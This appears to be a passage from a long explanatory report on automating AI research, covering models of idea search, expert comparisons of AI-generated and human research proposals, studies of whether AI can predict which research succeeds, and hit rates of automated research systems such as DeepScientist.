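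The two models make different predictions about patents. Under Kortum's power law, improvements are large and a constant number each year is enough, whereas under Jones's thin tail each improvement is small, so the number must keep rising. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum would expect, but 186,000 in 2019. Changes in patent law may explain part of that rise. However, Jones also cites other researchers' count of breakthrough patents, identified from the patents' text, which grew more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. This favours the thin tail, although the growth was far from steady and some of it reflects the rise of computing.

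A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to evaluate all these recipes. Jones recounts that when Paul Romer presented similar calculations, his fellow economist George Akerlof remarked that most of the combinations must be like chicken ice cream. Jones answers that people can reject such ideas at once, much as chess grandmasters find good moves without examining every line of play. He may be right, but then the model depends on researchers having good taste. An AI system can list a million combinations of known methods with almost no compute, but the list is of little use unless the system can also reject nearly all of them correctly and with few resources.

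Jones also assumes that the values of different recipes are independent. Two recipes that share 19 of their 20 ingredients will often be about equally good, so the million combinations are worth less than a million separate ideas. Jones leaves this problem for later work, but expects similar results if the correlation between recipes' values falls quickly as the recipes become less alike.

### Ideas out of reach

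In these models, any searcher can find any idea by making enough draws. Cunningham and Shetty, who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, drop that assumption. They compare research to picking apples from a tree. A human can reach every apple. An AI agent picks faster but can reach only a fraction λ of them, and no amount of extra effort will get it the rest. The share of apples left on the tree is

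λ × e^(−h − g) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

where h is the amount of human search and g is the amount of agent search, each adjusted for how fast that searcher finds apples. Agent search appears only in the term for the low apples.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, of which an agent can reach 60. Each round of spending lets the agent find half of the apples still within its reach, or lets a person find a fifth of all those remaining. If they work on separate, identical trees, the totals are:

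| Rounds | Apples picked by the agent | Apples picked by the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 45 | 36 |
| 3 | 53 | 49 |
| 4 | 56 | 59 |
| 10 | 60 | 89 |

The person overtakes the agent in the fourth round. If both can work on the same tree, the cheapest plan is to start with the agent and switch to the person after about 1.7 rounds, when the agent has picked 41 apples. By then so few low apples are left that a person picks more for the same money.

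We can therefore measure an agent by how much human work it can replace before it stalls. Cunningham and Shetty estimate this only loosely. In one place they say that in March 2026, agents could improve leading algorithms about as much as a week of professional work would, and in another they say around a month. Either way, a second run of the same agent won't add the same gain again, because the first run has already found most of the improvements the agent can reach. An agent will also look much better on code that only people have worked on than on code that another agent has already improved.

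Cunningham and Shetty base their evidence partly on the competition to train GPT-2 quickly. Muon, a new training method that a person devised, cut the training time by 21 per cent. Two patches from AI systems cut it by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, using standard tricks such as replacing loops with faster library calls. But Cunningham and Shetty also cite AlphaEvolve, a Google system that sped up an important piece of the code for training Gemini models by 23 per cent, so not all the improvements within reach of agents were small.

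If the model is right, a new AI system causes a burst of progress that soon fades, and the next burst requires a more capable system. Many other models of automated research predict a lasting increase in speed. In practice the bursts may be hard to see, because companies release new systems often and each human discovery can make further improvements possible for the agents.

The process could also sustain itself, since better algorithms produce better agents. Cunningham and Shetty measure an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, meaning how long those tasks take people. Growth becomes explosive if each doubling of this length leads to improvements that more than double it again in the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many undiscovered ideas are just beyond the agents' current abilities, which nobody knows. The March estimate provides little evidence about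 this, and it is already old.

The model has other weaknesses. It defines a low apple as any idea the agent can pick, so we can't use the model to identify those ideas in advance. If an agent stalls, the remaining ideas may be too hard for it, or it may need better instructions and tools. Epoch AI questions the assumption that searchers look for ideas independently, since researchers can divide up the work and differ in what they notice. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that they treat progress as purely a matter of thinking and leave out the compute needed for experiments. If agents need as many experiments as people do to find an apple, and compute is the main cost, even low apples won't be cheap to find.

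## Experiments on the quality of AI research ideas

Cunningham and Shetty's model separates the ideas an agent can find from those it can't. Researchers have also studied ideas directly by asking AI systems for research proposals and having experts compare them with proposals from people. In this section, "output" means proposals. A person can write one in a few hours, but the research it describes may take months.

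For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Of these, 49 wrote one proposal each and 79 reviewed proposals; 24 did both. All the proposals were about prompting, which means finding better ways to instruct a language model without retraining it. Such projects need little hardware, and a few have been very influential, including one that showed models solve more problems when they write out their reasoning.

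The AI proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. For each of seven topics, such as coding or factual accuracy, it used summaries of related papers to generate 4,000 short ideas. Software removed near-duplicates, and Claude ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked ideas formed one group of 49. Si picked a second group of 49 by hand from the same pool, and only 17 ideas were in both groups.

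Reviewers might prefer one group's topics or writing, so Si and colleagues controlled for both. They matched each expert's idea with an AI idea on the same topic. All proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in a uniform style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. However, the AI proposals were about a third longer, and some reviewers may have taken the extra length for thoroughness.

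The reviewers didn't know who had written what. These are their average scores, from 1 to 10:

| | Experts | AI, ranked by AI | AI, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were not significant.

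The study compared the AI's best ideas with roughly typical ideas from the experts. About 200 AI ideas per topic remained after duplicates were removed, so the AI's 49 were the best of roughly 1,400. The experts submitted one idea each. Most thought of it during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43 per cent of their past ideas, close to their median. A laboratory that wants to know what an AI system could offer may find this a fair test, since the system can generate thousands of ideas and sort them. But the scores are only weak evidence about the average AI idea. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such experiments, recommends reporting how many ideas a system generated and how the researchers selected them.

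The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Reviewers of finished papers at a major AI conference agreed 66 per cent of the time on the same measure. One idea's score is therefore very weak evidence of its quality, though an average over 49 ideas can still be informative.

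Novelty is particularly hard to judge because a reviewer may not know the earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts concluded that 24 per cent of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. In *rTaste* (2026), two recent AI models disagreed about novelty after searching the literature for precedents to 415 experiments that AI systems had proposed. Claude Opus 5.5 classified 93 per cent of the experiments as distinct from earlier work, and GPT-6.1 Sol only 72 per cent.

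### What happened when people carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether ideas from the earlier study led to good research. 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, 24 from the AI and 19 from experts. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

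| | Expert ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

The ideation–execution gap is the fall in an idea's rating between the proposal and the finished study. It was significantly larger for AI ideas than for expert ideas on all four measures. The expert ideas finished ahead on every measure, but none of the differences was significant when each idea counted once. When each review counted separately, the experts' lead was significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. So the AI ideas clearly lost their lead, but it is less certain that they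 ended up worse.

The reviewers liked the proposals much more than the results because someone reading a proposal has to guess whether the method will work, and many reviewers wrote as if it would. Nearly all reviewers of finished projects looked at how well the method performed. For example, an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" worked little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers of finished projects also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy use of computation, which reviewers had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

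Some proposals appealed to reviewers because they were overambitious. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", another AI idea, would have had native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers. A reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped human evaluations from six AI ideas and no expert ideas. When Si and colleagues left out those six, the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of expert ideas.

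Selection probably explains part of the gap. The AI ideas were chosen from a pool of thousands because they looked good as proposals. Part of that appeal probably came from errors in judging them, which became clear when the ideas were carried out. The experts' ideas weren't selected this way, so their scores would be expected to fall less. The AI ideas in the second study also happened to have unusually high proposal scores. They averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI proposals, so a fall of up to half a point might just be regression to the mean.

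A larger search makes this worse. Suppose again that a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the true values. On average, the best-looking of ten ideas will be 1.1 standard deviations below its score, and the best-looking of 1,000 will be 2.3 below. The larger search still finds a better idea on average.

The rule against changing the method may have hurt both groups. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, reconstructed the history of eight research ideas and found that the researchers had revised them in response to specific results or papers. Researchers in the execution study might have rescued some of the weaker ideas if they had been allowed to do the same.

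### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, and newer models write much better proposals. For *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected over 6,000 votes from 105 computer scientists, who compared pairs of AI proposals without knowing which systems had written them. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, GPT-5.1 scored 1,294 and GPT-4o, which came out a month before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 830. A gap that large implies experts would prefer GPT-5.1's proposal more than nine times in ten. But the study included no human proposals, and the experts' overall preferences closely followed how specific a proposal was, even though a specific plan can still fail.

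AI systems may already match people at planning a project that someone else has chosen. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, gave eight project goals to human researchers and to three models from mid-2025. Human reviewers rated the researchers' one-page plans 3.52 out of 5 on average and the models' plans 3.51.

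Choosing an approach seems harder. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models access to the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with human papers published in 2026. Eleven reviewers scored a sample of both from 0 to 100. The AI proposals scored only 4 points lower on presentation, but 11 lower overall and 20 lower on expected success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success.

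This comparison puts the AI systems at a disadvantage. The human sample contains only published papers, which leave out most failures. The reviewers also correctly identified AI-written proposals 86 per cent of the time, which may have affected their scores. Several of the models were small or inexpensive, well behind the best available in late 2026. None of these three studies carried out the AI proposals, so they can't show whether the ideation–execution gap has shrunk.

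### A preference for combining things

Even if AI ideas are as good as human ones on average, they may be good in a narrower range of ways. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier papers that its idea probably grew out of. They gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers to nine AI models and asked each for a new idea, so that the human and AI ideas had the same starting point.

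A language model then gave every idea one label for the reason for doing the research and one for the kind of method. The seven reasons included a contradiction, a missing explanation and a disconnect between separate lines of work. The seven kinds of method included a formal derivation, a new tool and a synthesis of existing approaches. The model's labels agreed well with those of human checkers on a sample.

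AI models were far more likely than people to propose connecting or combining work. About 12 per cent of the human ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47 to 64 per cent of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Synthesis was the main method in 5 per cent of the human ideas and 23 to 39 per cent of the AI ones. The reasons behind the human ideas were also more varied. They were spread about as evenly as if six of the seven reasons had been equally common, compared with between three and just over four for the AI models.

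Giving two of the models fuller summaries of the earlier papers didn't help, and letting two models reason at length before answering made them propose bridges even more often. On average, ideas from two companies' models were also more similar to each other than to the human idea from the same starting point. A company that adds a second model may therefore gain less variety than it expects.

People more often replaced or separated some part of an existing method. Zhong and colleagues give an example of the difference. Some language models contain many sub-networks, and a component called a router activates only a few of them for each word. Loading the sub-networks from slow memory takes time. The human researchers retrained the router to prefer recently used sub-networks. One AI proposal left the language model unchanged and added software to predict which sub-networks it would need. But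 another proposal from the same AI did suggest retraining the router, so the AI was able to produce that idea.

The experiment may exaggerate the AI models' preference for combining things, because connecting papers is an obvious response to being given six of them and asked for a new idea. The researchers who wrote the real papers also knew about failed experiments, colleagues' suggestions and much else that the models didn't. Chen and colleagues got similar results with different wordings of the request, but they didn't test systems that could run experiments before proposing an idea.

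### How many ideas are really different?

In Si and colleagues' first study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas that Claude generated on each topic were distinct, even though the instructions listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model to avoid them. Later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas, until the number of distinct ideas almost stopped growing.

The true number of distinct ideas may be higher. Software represented the meaning of each idea as a list of numbers and counted an idea as a repeat if its similarity to any earlier one exceeded 0.8, where 1 is identical. The last idea was compared with 3,999 others. If two different ideas on the same topic exceeded the threshold by accident once in 200 comparisons, independently each time, the method would find only about 200 distinct ideas among 4,000 even if no two were the same. Si and colleagues chose the threshold after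 looking at examples, so the error rate may well be lower, but even a very low rate matters with so many comparisons.

A similar problem affects the better-known claim in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that language models, even those from different companies, give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In its main example, 25 models asked for a metaphor about time supposedly gave only two, a river and a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 models. About 80 per cent of the answers mentioned a river, but the models also produced dozens of rarer metaphors. For other requests, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8, because answers to the same question share words and format. This study used different software from Si's,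 so its error rate doesn't apply to the research ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that the original study had no human answers for comparison, though they don't deny that the models repeat themselves. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and Mishra (2026) made that comparison for 23 models in 13 languages. They found that AI text was generally less varied than human text, although the difference depended on the model and language. Within single models, the result also held when they compared only the words used, without software for measuring meaning.

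Some of the repetition comes from giving every copy of a model the same instructions. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), the first product ideas of ten people covered about nine combinations of categories, while those from ten separate AI sessions covered fewer than two. Giving each session a description of a different ordinary person to imitate raised the number to more than nine. Zhong and colleagues got a similar effect by assigning topics. On their scale of idea diversity, proposals from a model called K2 Horizon scored 49 when it chose its own topics and 83 when each agent was assigned one, compared with 85 for 2026 papers on machine learning systems.

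Letting agents talk to each other is less promising. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents discussed a topic and wrote a proposal together. Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups of agents playing junior researchers produced much more varied proposals than interdisciplinary groups of agents playing experts (8.1 effective ideas against 4.7). Their quality scores were slightly lower (7.9 against 8.5 out of 10), so an evaluation based only on average quality would rank the expert groups higher.

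Agents that produce more varied ideas may still miss ideas that people find. Zhong and colleagues increased the number of proposals from two models up to 17-fold, until there were as many AI proposals as human papers. The share of human ideas that the proposals matched rose slowly and then levelled off, far below the rate at which human papers matched each other. Reviewers thought the unmatched proposals were less likely to succeed than the matched ones, though an unmatched proposal could still be a good idea that people have missed.

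### The average is not enough

A company can discard its failures, so its best ideas matter more than its average one. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), for instance, several models each carried out 50 of their own ideas, and the best results beat the original baseline. How many good ideas a system finds depends on the average quality of its ideas, how much that quality varies, and how many of the ideas are distinct.

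Suppose that a hit is a finished project with a true overall quality of at least 6, which on Si's scale is just good enough for a major AI conference. Take averages close to those in the execution study, 4.0 for experts and 3.4 for AI, and suppose that quality follows a normal distribution. The spreads in this table are invented:

| | Average | Spread (standard deviation) | Hit rate | Distinct ideas needed per hit |
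|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.3% | 44 |
| AI, more varied | 3.4 | 1.3 | 2.3% | 44 |
| AI, equally varied | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.5% | 215 |
| AI, less varied | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.06% | 1,700 |

With the same average quality, the AI system might need as many ideas as the experts or almost 40 times as many, depending on how much its ideas vary in quality. We can't yet tell from the experiments which row is right. In the ideation study, the overall scores of the AI proposals varied slightly more than those of the expert proposals, but the review scores of the finished projects varied slightly less for AI. Both figures include a lot of disagreement between reviewers, and the AI ideas had already been filtered, which could have changed their spread. To measure the spread properly, researchers would have to carry out a random sample of unfiltered AI ideas and get enough reviews of each to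 average out the disagreement.

The number of distinct ideas also limits how much generating more proposals helps. In the third row, 4,000 proposals on a topic should contain about 19 hits. If only 200 of the proposals are distinct, the company can expect about one distinct discovery, however many times it appears in the list. Another 4,000 proposals from the same instructions would add very little, so the company should probably change the topics and instructions before generating more.

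## Can AI tell which research will succeed?

How much a company gains from choosing among untested ideas depends on r, the correlation between a judge's scores and the ideas' true value. Researchers have started to measure how well AI systems judge research. Some check whether a model picks the same proposals as experts, and others compare its predictions with experimental results.

### Agreeing with experts

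*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models share the preferences of AI safety researchers. It began with 93 projects that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's research fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred what question might have motivated each project, then wrote new proposals to answer such questions. Filtering left 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not help. Afterwards, researchers agreed with those outside their discussion 49 per cent of the time, and this agreement reached 68 per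 cent only for judgements in which a researcher also reported strong confidence.

In 17 per cent of the disagreements, one researcher had simply misread the proposal. But 23 per cent came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise, and 21 per cent from giving different weight to importance, novelty and tractability.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77 per cent of the labels. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 per cent, and most of the others were close to 50. The labels were new, so the models can't have learned them in training. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points.

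Fable 5 agreed with 69 per cent of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed with only about a quarter on the other 18. Researchers and models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models often judged by this anyway, so part of their failure may be easy to fix.

Nobody carried out these proposals, so a model's score measures only how often it agrees with experts. If the experts make independent mistakes, 77 per cent agreement between them means that each is right about 87 per cent of the time, and a model that was always right would also score only about 87 per cent. If they share the same mistakes, they could agree just as often while being wrong much more often, and a model could get a high score by repeating their mistakes. Shared mistakes are a real possibility, since the reviewers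 in Si and colleagues' execution study overrated the AI proposals as a group.

### Predicting results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used actual results instead. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked their system to predict which had won on most of the benchmarks. The system combined a literature search with a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs. It was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 new pairs. To keep the answers from leaking, each new pair included a method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, and the search returned only earlier papers.

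Untrained models scored around 50 per cent and may have had some skill, although Wen and colleagues describe that score as no better than random guessing. They asked every question twice, with the methods in both orders, and marked the answer wrong if it changed. A model that guessed afresh each time would therefore score 25 per cent.

The human comparison covers only 45 difficult pairs about language models. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it, and their majority vote was right 22 times. The AI system was right 29 times. A difference of seven pairs could easily be luck, but the experts still did no better than guessing. Individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 69 per cent expected if all five had tossed coins. Experts do badly in other sciences too. In *SciPredict*, a benchmark of 405 experimental outcomes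 in physics, biology and chemistry, they got about 20 per cent right, and AI models got 14 to 26 per cent.

Authors usually report that their own method wins, so a system could score well just by picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the system was about as accurate when the older method had won. A more serious problem is that conference papers leave out most of the ideas that failed. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the system on 33 comparisons from the unpublished projects in Si's execution study, which no model could have seen. It was right on 21 of them, or 64 per cent, but coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

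Newer models can predict experimental results fairly well without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out changes to programs for eight past machine-learning competitions. Five models then predicted the new score from the existing code and the proposed change. Across 269 changes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.62 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.36 for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82 per cent of the time.

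These correlations would probably be lower for a company choosing what to test. Bansal and colleagues asked that half the changes make the program worse, and telling harmful changes from helpful ones is easier than ranking changes that are all meant to help. The competitions are also old and public, so the models' training data may have included what worked, although the particular runs were new. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 81 per cent of the variation on one task and 2 per cent on another.

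Bansal and colleagues' figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too large. They conclude that the models underestimate large effects, because an actual change of 2 units went with a predicted change of only about 1.2. But anyone who can't foresee everything should make moderate predictions, which will fall short of the largest effects.

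### Predicting what becomes popular

Experiments give a clear answer only after someone has chosen the question. To measure how well questions are chosen, researchers have mostly used citations or the growth of topics as proxies.

In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how many citations AI papers would receive in their first year. They fitted their models to papers from October 2023 to September 2024 and tested them on papers from the following year. They froze each author's record at the date of the paper so that the models couldn't use the author's later success. An AI agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing methods produced the best predictor, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual counts.

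Simpler predictors help explain this figure. One given only the past citations and publication records of the authors and their references reached 0.36, and one given only the title and abstract reached 0.29. For the papers' rank order, which gives less weight to a few huge successes, the text-only predictor did better (0.46 against 0.37). A model can therefore predict citations fairly well partly from researchers' fame, which is weak evidence of whether a method works.

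Baig and colleagues mention other tests that use citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. Velocity favours methods that other people can use immediately. A judge that predicted velocity perfectly would have rejected slow successes such as long short-term memory.

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) set models 500 tasks about the choices a researcher faces, such as which bottleneck to work on or which direction will gain momentum. The models could consult only papers from before a cut-off date, which in most tasks was the end of September or December 2025, and the correct answers came from later papers. They had no web access, and Tian and colleagues checked the models' answers for signs of information from after the cut-off. Tools for gathering evidence made the models' decisions easier to trace to sources, but the decisions matched later developments only modestly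 better. Agents often cited relevant papers but drew the wrong conclusions from them. Even a correct forecast might only identify a fashion, because many researchers can pursue a direction that proves unproductive.

### Can taste be trained?

Wen's results suggest that models can learn from past outcomes, and the model need not be large. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small open model on pairs of methods from public leaderboards. It chose the winner in 77 per cent of test pairs, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-5, under the same strict scoring as Wen's. No method appeared in both training and test pairs, but both sets came from the same leaderboards and years, and any of these models could already have been trained on the published results.

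The trained model's advantage disappeared on pairs from other fields that were reported in 2024 or later. Most trained versions scored 46 to 49 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 46. On Wen's test set, the best version reached 67 per cent, well above untrained GPT-4.1, so some of what it learned transferred. However, that version often justified its choice by saying that one idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

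Expert opinion is another possible training signal. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists who had recently posted preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers, and collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. Existing AI judges, which dated from 2025 or earlier, were near chance at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher, partly because they gave nearly every hypothesis a similar, middling score.

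Bao and colleagues then trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the ratings. Its versions for biology and social science predicted scientists' choices 62 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on the field and on whether the question was about novelty, feasibility or probability. Two reviewers of the same conference submissions agreed 61 per cent of the time, but they were judging finished papers, so the comparison is loose. Bao's team removed passages that gave away the authors' own hypotheses, but the scientists' preferences are harder to remove. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new, and a model trained on their ratings would learn those preferences too.

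Citations offer far more data. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge model trained to pick the more cited of two papers from their titles and abstracts. Its scores serve as the reward for training a second model to propose ideas. The second model could learn to propose better ideas, or just ideas that sound like highly cited papers. Only carrying out the ideas would show which.

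A laboratory's own records may be the most useful signal of which experiments will succeed. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments in nine settings, which had taken more than 170,000 hours on H100s, powerful AI chips. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gain from changes whose results it had not seen. Without any records, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.51 across five settings. When the prompt included earlier experiments from the same setting, the average rose to 0.77.

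In one setting with 13 models, the weakest model with records ranked experiments better than the strongest model without them. Making one model reason as long as possible raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records raised the correlation to 0.89.

Some of this improvement comes from looking up similar experiments. A simple formula that averaged the most similar past results beat Opus 5 in four of the five settings when Opus 5 had no records. But records from other settings also helped Opus 5, raising its average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a second group of tests, where the formula's was 0.36. In one case, the formula predicted that a variant of the training method Muon would improve results in a setting that already used Muon, because such variants had mostly helped elsewhere. The variant made the results worse, and Opus 5 had predicted this almost exactly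 even without records.

AI companies have far more private research records than outsiders, including records of the failures that published papers omit, so their AI may be better at predicting which research will succeed than public tests suggest. These predictions could also come to need very little computing time. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that a model trained on past runs uses far less than large prompted models do.

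### What a judge is worth

An accuracy on pairs can be turned into a rough value of r. Suppose that the judge's scores and the true values follow normal distributions, and that the pairs are random. Then

r = sin(π × (accuracy − ½))

so 50 per cent accuracy gives r = 0 and 100 per cent gives r = 1. The last column of the table uses the noisy-selection formula. It shows how many random ideas a company would have to test to gain as much as it would by taking the judge's favourite out of 1,000 untested ones.

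| Study | Judge | Result | r | Equivalent random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Fable 5 | 60% of pairs | 0.31 | 4 |
| Wen and colleagues | Trained GPT-4.1, 45 difficult pairs | 64% of pairs | 0.44 | 8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Opus 5 without records | Rank correlation 0.51 | 0.52 | 14 |
| Bansal and colleagues | Opus 5.5 | Correlation 0.70 | 0.70 | 50 |
| Wen and colleagues | Trained GPT-4.1, all pairs | 77% of pairs | 0.75 | 80 |
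| Wang and colleagues | Opus 5 with records | Rank correlation 0.77 | 0.79 | 115 |

Raising a judge's accuracy from 64 to 77 per cent makes its choice worth ten times as many random tests.

The figures are optimistic for several reasons. The top row measures value by what experts like, and its pairs had clear favourites, so they were easier to judge than random pairs. The calculation also assumes that a judge is as accurate about the best ideas as about ordinary ones. If a company trains a model to produce ideas that the judge rates highly, the model will start to produce ideas that the judge overrates.

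A better judge helped less in a search where Wang and colleagues let it choose 24 experiments over several rounds. Starting with records from the same setting improved the best result by only 16 per cent, although records had greatly improved the ranking.

### Choosing a series of experiments

A researcher working on a problem makes many such choices and learns from each result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this kind of taste on eight private tasks, including choosing training data and modelling human preferences. The model under test decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carried them out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each task.

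Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard with less than half the experiment compute, a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

Claude Opus 5 was near chance on TASTE but roughly matched the human standard on four of these tasks, with a multiplier of 1.12. It probably did better here because Jaffe and Sherburn supply the problem and a reliable score after every experiment. When they hid the scoring method on the same four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the human experts had the score when they did the tasks.

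The models were also worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was more than random variation. Those experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the tasks may have been too short for invention. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months. Newer models reach a good result much sooner than older ones, but their final results are not much better. Cunningham and Shetty's apple pickers would show the same pattern if they became faster but not much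 taller.

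## What automated research systems get per attempt

The models in Jaffe and Sherburn's test only chose experiments for a problem that came with a reliable score. Some systems run nearly the whole research loop: they generate ideas, choose which to test, write and run the code, and use the results to generate more ideas. Their software logs every step, so, unlike human careers, they leave a record of failed ideas. In this section, output means ideas tested or, in mathematics, problems attempted.

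### From 5,000 ideas to 21 advances

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave their system, DeepScientist, three recently published methods to improve. One identifies which agent in a team of AI agents caused a task to fail, one makes language models generate text faster, and one detects AI-written text. People chose these tasks and got the published code working, and three experts checked the system's output.

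In each cycle, a language model reads the system's records of papers, earlier ideas and results, looks for a weakness in the current method, and proposes ways to fix it. Another model then gives each idea three scores from 0 to 100, for usefulness, quality and exploration value. DeepScientist tests the idea with the highest weighted total. The exploration score gives unfamiliar ideas a chance against safe variations on earlier successes. If the new method beats the baseline, other agents run follow-up experiments and write a paper.

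| Task | Ideas | Tested | Advances | Advances per test | Advances per idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the agent at fault | 1,077 | 196 | 12 | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| Detecting AI-written text | 2,472 | 600 | 7 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Generating text faster | 1,330 | 312 | 2 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| All three | 4,879 | 1,108 | 21 | 1.9% | 0.4% |

The same system's hit rate was ten times as high on one task as on another. It was highest where the published method was weakest (12 to 17 per cent accuracy) and lowest on a task that engineers had already optimised heavily. A hit rate therefore depends as much on the problem as on the researcher.

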